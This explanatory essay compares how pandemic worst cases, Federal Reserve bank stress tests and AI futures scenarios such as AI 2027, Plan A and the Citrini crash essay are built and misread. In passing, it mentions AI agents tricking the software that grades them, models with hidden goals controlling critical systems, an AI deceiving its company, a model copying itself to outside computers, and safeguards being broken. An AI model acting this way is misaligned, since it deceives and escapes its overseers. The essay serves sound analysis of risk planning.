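Officials had described the worst cases as scenarios, not predictions, but this was easy to miss. A 2010 review of the swine flu response had warned that people might read them as predictions. When Hancock took office in 2018, a single sentence in his briefing gave a 3 percent annual chance of a flu pandemic and a toll of 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent was for a flu pandemic of any severity, while the death toll was for the reasonable worst case. A minister who combined the two figures would have greatly overestimated the chance of so many deaths.

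Hallett wants officials to give likelihood less weight and to consider several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, who led the civil service in early 2020, said in evidence that the government was slow to act because it paid too much attention to how likely the worst case was.

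More scenarios mean more work. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the inquiry that her unit did not have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemics. That is a fair objection to writing dozens of scenarios, but adding just one, about a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu, might have revealed that the country could not trace contacts on a large scale.

The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Its documents clearly show what officials failed to plan for, but not how many people would have survived with a better plan. Hallett says only that the country might have avoided some of the harm. The UK government's 2022 risk assessment included broader pandemic scenarios. The government said in its response to the inquiry's second report that it had also changed its crisis structures and published a new resilience plan in July 2025.

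### Imaginary recessions for real banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators began testing whether large banks could survive another one. Each year, the Federal Reserve writes a "severely adverse" scenario and uses its own models and the banks' data to calculate how much each bank would lose over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent, and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

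The Federal Reserve stresses that its scenarios are not "forecasts", according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Fed also publishes a baseline scenario that follows the average expectations of private economists, so readers can see how far the hypothetical recession departs from the expected path of the economy.

The main result is each bank's capital ratio, roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks tested would lose more than $708 billion in total but would all stay above their minimum capital requirements. According to *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, their combined ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, and loans would cause $625 billion of the losses.

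Normally, the more a bank loses in the test, the larger the "stress capital buffer" it must hold (Emirates 24/7, *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?*, 2026). Suppose a bank must always have a capital ratio of at least 4.5 percent, and the test lowers its ratio by 3 points. Ignoring dividends and other requirements, it would need 7.5 percent before any recession started to still have 4.5 percent at the worst point. The scenario can be used to set the buffer even if everyone agrees that the recession probably won't happen.

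The Federal Reserve has suspended this link for now and is keeping the existing buffers through 2027 while it considers public comments on its models. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined ratio fell by only 1.8 points, less than in the previous few years. *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (regreport.info, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve admitted this was partly due to unintended volatility in the models. So even with plentiful data, a stress test may not be precise enough to set a legal requirement without further checks.

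Passing the test is weak evidence that testing has made banks safer, because the Federal Reserve writes the scenario and builds the models that determine who passes. Real crises provide better evidence. In April 2020, American unemployment reached almost 15 percent, well above the peak in the 2026 scenario, and the large banks continued to lend. But the government was spending trillions of dollars to support households and businesses, which prevented many of the loan losses that a recession usually causes. Large banks also hold much more capital than they did before 2008, though regulators tightened other capital rules during the same years.

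The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 revealed a different weakness. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and its customers withdrew their money within days. The bank had grown so quickly that it had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's test, but the test might not have exposed the problem anyway, because the main scenarios in those years combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. Like the British flu plan, they were severe but did not cover the danger that arrived. The tests have probably made large banks better able to survive a deep recession, but there is much less reason to think they protect banks from other kinds of crisis.

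### What AI planners can borrow

Labeling a scenario "not a prediction" does little by itself to stop people from reading it as one. RCP8.5 and the British worst cases both began as explorations of what might happen, and people still took them for forecasts. The bank scenarios are harder to misread because they come with a baseline and a rule for using the results. A group that publishes an AI catastrophe scenario could likewise publish a milder scenario beside it and name the decision that the catastrophe is meant to test.

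The British example shows the risk of choosing scenarios only for their severity. A government that prepares only for chatbots that give bad medical advice and for a superintelligence that kills everyone leaves a gap as wide as the British one between 200 deaths and 820,000. It might have no plan for AI-assisted attacks that shut down hospitals for a month, or for a company that loses control of one system but could still regain it. As in climate research, many extreme scenarios can hide such gaps if most start from the same extreme assumption.

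AI scenarios should also begin early enough for people to prevent the disaster. A story that opens after an AI has taken over the armed forces would let officials plan only for the aftermath, which was the error of the 2011 pandemic strategy. *AI 2027* avoids this by splitting into its two endings while people can still change course.

Scenarios also need regular review. Climate modellers took 15 years to replace RCP8.5 with a substantially lower top pathway, but AI forecasts can go out of date much faster, as Lifland's changing forecast dates show. Writers who want officials to keep using a scenario should review its assumptions at least once a year.

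### What AI planners don't have

The Federal Reserve can estimate how much credit card debt would go unpaid at 10 percent unemployment because it has data on past job losses and missed payments. British officials based their estimate of a 3 percent annual chance of a flu pandemic on three pandemics in the 20th century. Such records can mislead, as the SARS scenario did, but they give planners an initial basis for estimates. Planners have no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate their frequency or damage. Companies do have data on smaller failures, such as cyberattacks and models that disobey instructions, but nobody knows how to extrapolate from these to a permanent loss of control.

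AI also has no agreed baseline. Economists usually disagree about next year's unemployment rate by a percentage point or so, which makes their average a useful reference. Forecasts for AGI differ by more than twenty years, so anyone who used either the expert panel's dates or the *AI 2027* team's as a baseline would be taking a side in the dispute the baseline was meant to help people judge.

The new climate scenarios suggest a way around this. The Medium scenario assumes that the policies of 2025 continue, but it isn't presented as the most likely future. An AI baseline could likewise assume that current laws stay in force and that recent trends in computing power and AI capabilities continue. In climate research, this method produces a future milder than the worst case, but it might not in AI, because Lifland and his colleagues found that recent trends could lead to a superhuman AI researcher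 by mid-2028. The baseline could then itself be an extreme future, and writers would need a separate scenario in which the trends slow down.

Regulators could start with tests that need neither a record of past losses nor a baseline. They could tell an AI company, without warning, to act as if one of its models had begun copying itself to outside computers, then measure how long the company took to find and shut down every copy. Annual drills would show which companies were improving, but not how likely such an escape is or whether a more capable model would evade detection.

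## How does the answer depend on a scenario's declared purpose?

Whether a writer has given extreme futures too much room depends on what the scenario is for. A recession with 10 percent unemployment is a poor forecast for next year but a good test of whether banks can absorb losses. Likewise, a story in which people lose control of AI can be a poor forecast but a useful test of a government's plans.

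In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenarios by the question a user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative ones what could happen, and normative ones how to reach a particular goal. The predictive group includes "what-if" scenarios, which follow the consequences of a specified event without claiming that the event is likely. Stress tests are closest to these, but their standards differ so much from those of ordinary forecasts that it helps to put them in a fourth category, along with the warnings that writers on AI often build from the same material. Each of the four purposes has its own rules about extreme futures.

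| Purpose | Futures that belong | Overrepresentation allowed | What the writer owes the reader | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What the writer thinks likeliest or most typical | None | Probabilities and dates | Events go against the main claims, or nobody can check them |
| Exploration | Plausible futures that differ in important ways | Some, so that rarer futures get a place | How the writer chose the set, and what is missing | The real future falls outside the range |
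| Stress test or warning | Severe conditions that a plan must survive or people could prevent | As much as the test needs | The plan or danger in question, and a milder case for comparison | The test misses the trouble that arrives, or readers can't act on it |
| Recommendation | A future the writer wants and thinks achievable | The preferred future can fill the whole story | Which steps the writer takes for granted, and how likely people are to take them | The plan breaks down on paper, or does harm if people follow only part of it |

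### Prediction: one story with two endings

*AI 2027* states at the start that "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It was written forwards, one period at a time, until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Writing forwards suits a prediction, because a writer who starts with a chosen ending will tend to pick events that lead there.

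The AI Futures Project hoped that concrete claims would let people see years later who had been right, but a story is hard to grade. When the project graded its own predictions for 2025, one reader asked in the comments when two of the fictional AI systems came out, because the story and a graph circulating online seemed to give different dates. Another objected to treating continual learning, an AI's ability to keep learning while in use, as a prediction for 2025 when the story puts it in early 2027.

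Some details also matter much less than others. Lifland said on AXRP that the team wrote what it thought most likely about the biggest questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's role, and then filled in details that it knew were improbable. For the AI's goals, the team chose a hypothesis that he remembered giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If a story has ten such details, each with an independent 15 percent chance of being right, there is about a 20 percent chance that all ten will be wrong, even if the writers judged every probability perfectly. Readers can allow for this only if the writers say which claims they stand behind.

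The date caused the most confusion. The team added its note about most likely and median years more than seven months after publication, and newspapers still misreported the date. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed errors in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some had implied that the team was once confident about 2027, and several had compared its old most likely year with a new median.

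Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, with his new median, 2030, makes his forecast look three years later, which exaggerates the change. According to Lifland on AXRP, the median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030, and the most likely year by one or two, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A forecast with a year in its title should give both the median and the most likely year when it is published.

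The team finished the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. It then went back to the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Lifland told AXRP that the team added this slowdown ending to show what success might look like and which decisions led to it, and because it worried that a single ending would make people overestimate its confidence. He also thought two endings would appeal to a wider range of readers.

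The second ending conveys uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date, which readers later misunderstood. A third branch in which coding automation stalls in 2027 would have shown that the team was also unsure about timing. But it would have taken a lot of work to write, since Lifland said that even moving the story back by a year or halving the speed of takeoff would have.

Readers may also assume that two endings are equally likely. The team considered the race more plausible, and could have shown by how much by giving a percentage at the fork. If the writers gave it 70 percent, for example, readers who assumed even odds would underestimate it by 20 points.

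### Exploration: five British futures

Exploratory scenarios are for planners who don't trust any single forecast. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on Convergence Analysis's approach, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions, so planners should also check how a strategy would fare in several plausible futures.

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, identified six "critical uncertainties" in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026): how capable AI becomes, who can build and use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, whether it replaces workers, and how far countries cooperate. It gave each a scale from 1 to 5, with plausible extremes for 2030 at either end. Even the lowest score for capability means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, so all five of the report's futures include substantial progress in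 AI.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic gain, with most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many countries and companies compete, and malicious use spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work |
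| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI with hidden goals in control of critical systems |

An earlier version from 2023 shows how the office chooses scenarios. It had five uncertainties, and combining the two ends of each scale gave 32 possible futures. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A future could therefore be chosen over a more likely one because it differed more from the others. For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption and rewrote all the stories. It added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

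The office wants the scenarios to be "stretching", so that officials question their assumptions, and it puts estimates of likelihood outside the report's scope. That is reasonable for an official who wants to know whether a policy works in all five futures. But if the policy works in four and fails in Take-Off, she has to decide how much weight to give Take-Off, and the report has no likelihood estimates to help her. She may simply count the scenarios and give Take-Off a one in five chance. That is close to the 23 percent that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to "rapid progress" by 2030, but the match is a coincidence.

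The report also implies that some scenarios are more likely than others. Its key findings include an expectation that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and nations compete, seem less likely. A careful reader can infer this, but a rough ranking of the scenarios by likelihood would be more useful to everyone else.

All five futures leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. This is sensible for testing policies, but it makes the scenarios worse than the future Britain should expect if some of its policies work. Anyone who reads them as forecasts will therefore be too pessimistic.

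An exploratory set can also become too narrow when forecasts change. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the office's five scenarios, AI starts to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2029. When the office published the set in June 2026, that was much earlier than Lifland's median date for a similar milestone, but by November he and his colleagues saw a substantial chance of reaching it before 2028. If that happens, even Take-Off will have been too slow, and officials who planned for all five scenarios will still be unprepared.

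### A plateau, and a future left out on purpose

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents another set of five scenarios, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Each has more than one possible ending. One of them, The Plateau, is about slow progress. Companies run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. In 2027, the leading company makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

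In the ending called A Bright Winter, the attempt disappoints and AI shares crash, but people keep using cheap and helpful tools, and by 2029 AI seems like an ordinary technology. In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar system that anyone can download, and within months a group breaks its safeguards. Hackers then use it to attack retailers, delivery networks and local governments. Britain's pandemic plans left out medium-sized disasters of this kind, and this one starts from a slow future.

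The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by reducing 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions and considering the 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it later revised with the help of 20 outside experts. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided to concentrate on helping policymakers understand each possibility.

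The centre left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download but large-scale misuse does not follow, a choice that is hard to defend in an exploratory set. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A legislator deciding whether to restrict such models then sees only futures in which restrictions look wise. To judge them fairly, she also needs a future in which restrictions would block some benefits and prevent very little misuse. The British set comes closer to this, since in Slow Burn the downloadable models narrow the gap with the best private ones while defences generally keep up. The centre did disclose its choice, so a careful user can add the missing case.

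Calm scenarios can go out of date too. In The Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 instead. A set of scenarios that keeps a slow future whose premise has already failed covers a smaller range of futures than it seems to.

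### Stress tests and warnings

A stress test can focus entirely on an extreme future, just as a fire drill covers only fires. The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, according to its *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027 of the team's story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction.

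In some games the AI follows human intentions and in others it doesn't, governments may intervene or do nothing, and a few games escalate to a world war. Organisers can therefore start from severe conditions without deciding on a severe ending. An exercise whose outcome depends on the players can also show which decisions made a difference.

Warnings need more justification than tests do. The organiser of a test only has to show that the conditions would reveal something useful about a plan. Someone who issues a warning is also claiming that the danger is likely enough to act on and that acting would help. The research firm Citrini labelled its 2026 story of an AI-driven economic crisis a scenario, not a prediction. Writers who use such a label don't have to get the dates right, but they still need to give a rough probability if they want readers to change their plans.

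It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was right. Suppose a disaster has a 30 percent chance of happening if nobody acts, and a scenario persuades a government to act and cut the chance to 10 percent. The disaster will then probably not happen, and critics may call the scenario a false alarm. But it probably wouldn't have happened even if the government had done nothing, so its absence doesn't show whether the writers were right. Writers can make a warning easier to judge by naming earlier signs that should appear whether or not people respond, such as AI reaching a given level of capability by a certain date.

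### Recommendation: writing a plan as a story

Many readers could mistake the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for advice, since people survive only in that ending. To prevent this, the team added a note explaining that they thought slowing down was better than racing but did not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They promised quite different recommendations.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement of *AI 2040* calls the new scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one that is "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than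 one year.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They use these heavily guarded systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

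Unusually, the story stipulates that the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves believably and cheats when that helps them. This is why the missing 1.5 percent of chips matters. The writers assume that China has hidden them and is using them to develop a dangerous military AI. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the agreement has to achieve its aims before then.

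AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. In the team's own story, it had wanted two countries to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team realised that neither country could check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. It therefore added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. A list of policies could easily have included the pause but left out the programme.

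The method can also show that a policy misses the main problem. If a company must either trust an AI that may be deceiving it or lose its lead to China, a law that makes it pay for any damage may not affect the decision. The team likewise rejects retraining for people who lose office jobs to AI, because in its story AI will soon be able to do their new jobs too.

That conclusion depends on the scenario. In Slow Burn, AI displaces mainly junior workers in a few sectors, and many of them take large pay cuts to change careers. Retraining could help them a great deal. Anyone who tests policies only against fast takeoffs will discard some that suit slower futures, so their advice will be skewed toward extreme ones.

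The team acknowledges much of this, listing false confidence and excessive attachment to one story among the method's drawbacks. It notes that writing a scenario in detail may make its writers overestimate its likelihood. Montgomery and Nelson also warn that planners are more likely to cling to their first estimate when they work from a single scenario. The team responds by favouring policies that would work in many plausible worlds and by writing many scenarios. It compares a good story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should require but which is not enough to win the contract.

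Readers questioned other assumptions. One pointed out that leaders often act from ego or whim, so checking whether countries are following their incentives may give the wrong answer. Another noted that Plan A has American leaders accepting, by 2028, the AI safety community's view of the race with China, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies.

### How good is a plan that may not happen?

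Alexander suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, Alexander wants people to ask whether it is part of a vision as good as Plan A. This question is useful for judging another grand strategy but unfair to a modest proposal, because the comparison covers how good the plans would be and leaves out how likely anyone is to carry them out.

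For example, an international agreement might lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points but have only a 5 percent chance of adoption. Campaigning for it would lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 1 point on average. Campaigning for a reporting law that lowers the chance by 3 points and has a 60 percent chance of passing would lower it by up to 1.8 points. But if the agreement had a 10 percent chance of adoption, campaigning for it would lower the chance by up to 2 points, more than the reporting law. So the ranking can depend on an estimate that readers of a recommendation rarely see. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A by the time he appeared on its podcast.

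A plan that works well when everyone follows it may do harm if they stop halfway. If countries put most of the world's AI chips under joint control and then fall out, each will know exactly where the others' data centres are. That could deter cheating or make an attack easier. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, so a story in which Plan A collapses in 2034 would be a valuable addition to the one in which it succeeds.

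A recommendation also depends on a forecast of the problem it is meant to solve. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters". Someone who gives that future a 40 percent chance can still support Plan A, but should ask what the plan's downsides would be if it turned out to be unnecessary.

Readers may misunderstand the year in this title too. In the story, people hand some powers of government to AI in 2040 and superintelligence follows the same year, but Alexander says the quick succession is "just for narrative flow". If making superintelligence safe took until 2100, he thinks people should wait until then.

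### When one scenario has several purposes

*AI 2027* has several stated purposes besides accuracy. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted a story because it reaches a wide audience and makes the subject feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument does. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo hoped the story would help people prepare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to explain why they disagreed.

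A forecast can be persuasive and still be honest if the wish to persuade doesn't change what it predicts. Alexander's post gives some reason to ask whether accuracy alone determined the date. He says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". He advises readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly. The scenario itself, however, described the story as the team's "best guess".

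These descriptions can both be accurate. In the earlier example of a lopsided forecast, 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but AGI had only a 28 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. A story set in 2027 would then be the forecaster's best single guess and also faster than 72 percent of the futures she considers possible. But a reader who sees only "best guess" will expect AGI sooner than one who sees only "80th percentile fast".

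Writers who declare several purposes can also change which one they want to be judged by when they are criticized. If someone disputes the date, they can say the story was only meant to start a discussion, and if someone asks why it deserves attention, they can point to their forecasting record. The AI Futures Project made this harder for itself by offering $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario. These offers suggest that it cared about accuracy.

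When a scenario's purposes conflict, the most demanding one should set the standard. A scenario that claims to be accurate should give probabilities, even if it is also meant as a warning. If *AI 2027* helps bring about a slowdown, its prediction of a race will be wrong partly because its warning worked. Writers who declare both aims should say beforehand which claims assume that nobody acts on the warning.

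The British set also has mixed purposes. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios both to stretch officials' thinking and to serve as a "shared baseline" for departments. A common set makes it easier for the health and transport departments to coordinate their plans. But if the five scenarios leave out something important, every department is likely to miss it.

### Can one writer answer for the whole collection?

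Someone might read a forecast, a stress test and a warning in the same month, all about losing control of AI. Even if each is reasonable for its purpose, the reader might conclude from the three together that hardly anyone expects anything else.

No single writer can prevent this, partly because some scenarios reach far more people than others. If one extreme scenario has a million readers and nine calmer ones have 10,000 each, the extreme one is a tenth of the collection but accounts for 92 percent of the reading. This can happen because the extreme scenario is well written, without any of the writers doing anything wrong.

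Writers can still look at what others have published before choosing a subject. In the earlier example of five planning teams with diminishing returns, the best division put three teams on catastrophe and one on each of the other futures, for a total value of about 1.19. If five groups of scenario writers faced the same returns and all chose catastrophe without consulting one another, they would produce only about 0.97. They would lose almost a fifth of the achievable value, even though each group could say that catastrophe was the most important subject.

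The AI Futures Project tried to widen the collection by offering $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, and one of the team's advisers wrote a different branch of the story. Lifland told AXRP that the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped. The offer was open to any kind of future, and one of the three earlier works it gave as examples of the right quality was *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The team's own second scenario, Plan A, again starts from a world on course for superintelligence by 2030.

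Funders and governments are better placed to correct the imbalance, because they can pay for several scenarios at once and see which futures are missing. A prize for the best scenario in which AI progress stalls after 2028, or in which a company loses and then regains control of a system, would add more to the existing collection than another prize open to any scenario.

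## What have extreme scenarios done once published?

Writers can't control how people use a scenario once it is published. In February 2026, a story about an AI-driven crash set off a week of argument on Wall Street, and many people treated it as a forecast even though its preface said it wasn't one. *AI 2027* has had a longer and more mixed reception. Both cases help test the criticism that frightening stories about AI make the events they describe more likely.

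### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) appeared on Sunday 22 February and became known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, who founded the investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its only aim was to model a possibility that others had hardly explored. Van Geelen and Shah hoped it would leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely but very large losses.

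The rest is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Companies have been laying off office workers and spending part of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and turn to AI to cut costs. AI shopping agents compare every delivery app and avoid card fees, which ruins DoorDash's business and hurts American Express. Former high earners then struggle to pay their mortgages. The memo ends with a reminder that it is still February 2026 and none of this has begun.

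The disclaimer covers only part of the essay. In the closing lines, the writers say they are certain that some of the events won't happen, but "equally certain" that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate. They also state flatly that human intelligence will lose some of its premium. Readers who found a prediction in the essay were therefore partly right, because it forecasts the trend that causes its hypothetical crash.

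The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). By Monday, coverage had begun to present the scenario as a forecast. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) read "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", although the article below it spoke of a scenario and of what "may" happen. A later headline, IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, also presented it as a forecast. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) described the essay as financial fiction but also wrote that it "insists" software and consulting jobs are collapsing now, whereas the essay dates the sharp fall in those job postings to the end of 2026.

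### What moved the market on 23 February?

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Citrini's essay might have helped to push share prices down that Monday, and that no fiction released by its own writers had done this before. The S&P 500 fell 1 percent that day, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, fell 1.7 percent.

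There was plenty of other news. On Saturday, President Trump had raised a planned tariff on imports from 10 to 15 percent. In *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, an Associated Press report, Choe (2026) attributed the day's drop to the tariffs and to investors continuing to sell shares in companies that AI might hurt, and did not mention Citrini. Reporters gave different reasons for the falls in different shares.

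| Company | Fall on 23 February | Reason reporters gave |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language used on IBM machines |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | It owns software companies, and the lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals |
| DoorDash and American Express | over 6.5% | Citrini's essay |
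| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm cancelled flights |

The fourth row, from The Edge Singapore, is the strongest evidence for an effect. Neither a tariff nor a tool for old computer code much threatens a food delivery company, and the essay had described DoorDash's ruin in detail. KKR is a less useful example. A news report quoted on Slashdot says Citrini had named it too, but *Stock Market Update*, a daily commentary from Briefing.com, points out that such firms were already under pressure from Blue Owl's restrictions the week before.

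The timing doesn't show whether the essay or the higher tariff caused the fall. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a note written around midday, reports that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before AI fears took hold. Both the essay and the tariff were public before trading began, so the early rise counts equally against either as the sole cause. Investors were also afraid of AI before the essay came out. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the index fell 1.6 percent on 12 February, ten days before the essay, as investors sold shares in companies they expected AI to hurt, which was a bigger drop than the one people attribute to Citrini.

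A researcher could compare the companies named in the essay with similar ones it left out, excluding any that had news of their own. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies how news about AI agents affects share prices, but does not report 23 February separately because the date overlaps with its window for the next day's news. When several alarming reports about AI arrive within two days, it is hard to tell from share prices which of them mattered.

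The economist Paul Krugman allowed that the Citrini essay "may have played a role". His *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says panicked thousands of Americans because they were already on edge. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and that only about 2 percent of people reached by a ratings survey that night were listening to the play. Journalists enjoy reporting that a story caused a panic, which is a reason to be cautious about the Citrini episode too.

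### What the fall says about beliefs

If the essay caused the whole 1.04 percent fall in the S&P 500, and investors thought its scenario would cut the index by 38 percent, they needed to raise the scenario's probability by only about 2.7 percentage points (1.04 ÷ 38). For DoorDash, a fall of 6.5 percent implies a rise of about 7 points if the scenario would destroy 90 percent of the company's value. Investors could have made either change without mistaking the story for a forecast. An investor who had never considered that AI agents might bypass delivery apps could reasonably adjust by this much.

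Even these figures may overstate how far beliefs moved. Some investors probably sold because they expected others to sell, which requires no view about 2028. The calculation also covers only people who trade, not the millions who read the post or its headline and owned no shares.

Five days after publication, van Geelen put the scenario's probability at "maybe 10, 15 percent" and said his own expectations were probably closer to those of his critics. He was speaking on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He said he had learned that people will skip a disclaimer even if it is in capitals or bold type, and that he would not have named individual companies if he had known the piece would get 30 million views. He thought the format made sense for clients, because an investor can profit from ten scenarios even if nine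 are wrong. According to Oninvest, he also told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made the report free if he had foreseen the reaction.

A paywall would have kept the essay among people used to reading bear cases. Putting the 10 to 15 percent estimate in the preface would have been simpler. It would also have been more informative than "not a prediction," which could also describe an event with a 45 percent chance, since that isn't the most likely outcome either.

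A betting market offers another measure of belief, though a poor one. Kalshi opened a contract on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen by July 2028. On the day of the podcast, its price implied a chance of 11.6 percent, close to van Geelen's own figure. In March, Kalshi reported that it had passed 30 percent. The contract pays out if any three of these five things happen:

- unemployment exceeds 10 percent
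- the S&P 500 falls more than 30 percent
- house prices fall more than 10 percent in a year in at least one of six large cities
- labour's share of national income drops below 50 percent
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier

AI doesn't have to cause any of them. A severe recession after a war or a banking crisis could meet the first three, so someone who thought Citrini was entirely wrong about AI could still buy the contract. The rise to 30 percent therefore doesn't show that more people came to believe the story.

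### The argument over the mechanism

Two days after the essay, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It mocks the idea that anyone could infer the path of job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though Citrini had disclaimed such certainty. Unemployment was 4.28 percent, postings for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. These figures are good evidence that no crisis had started, which Citrini had also said, but they are weaker evidence about 2028.

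Citadel also argued that new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. Replacing office workers, it said, would take far more computing power than people now use, and if that demand made computing more expensive than labour for some tasks, companies would keep the workers. Van Geelen replied that such a curve measures the number of users, whereas AI can also improve within software people already have, as when word processors gained spellcheck. He added that the rising job postings include jobs for engineers to build AI.

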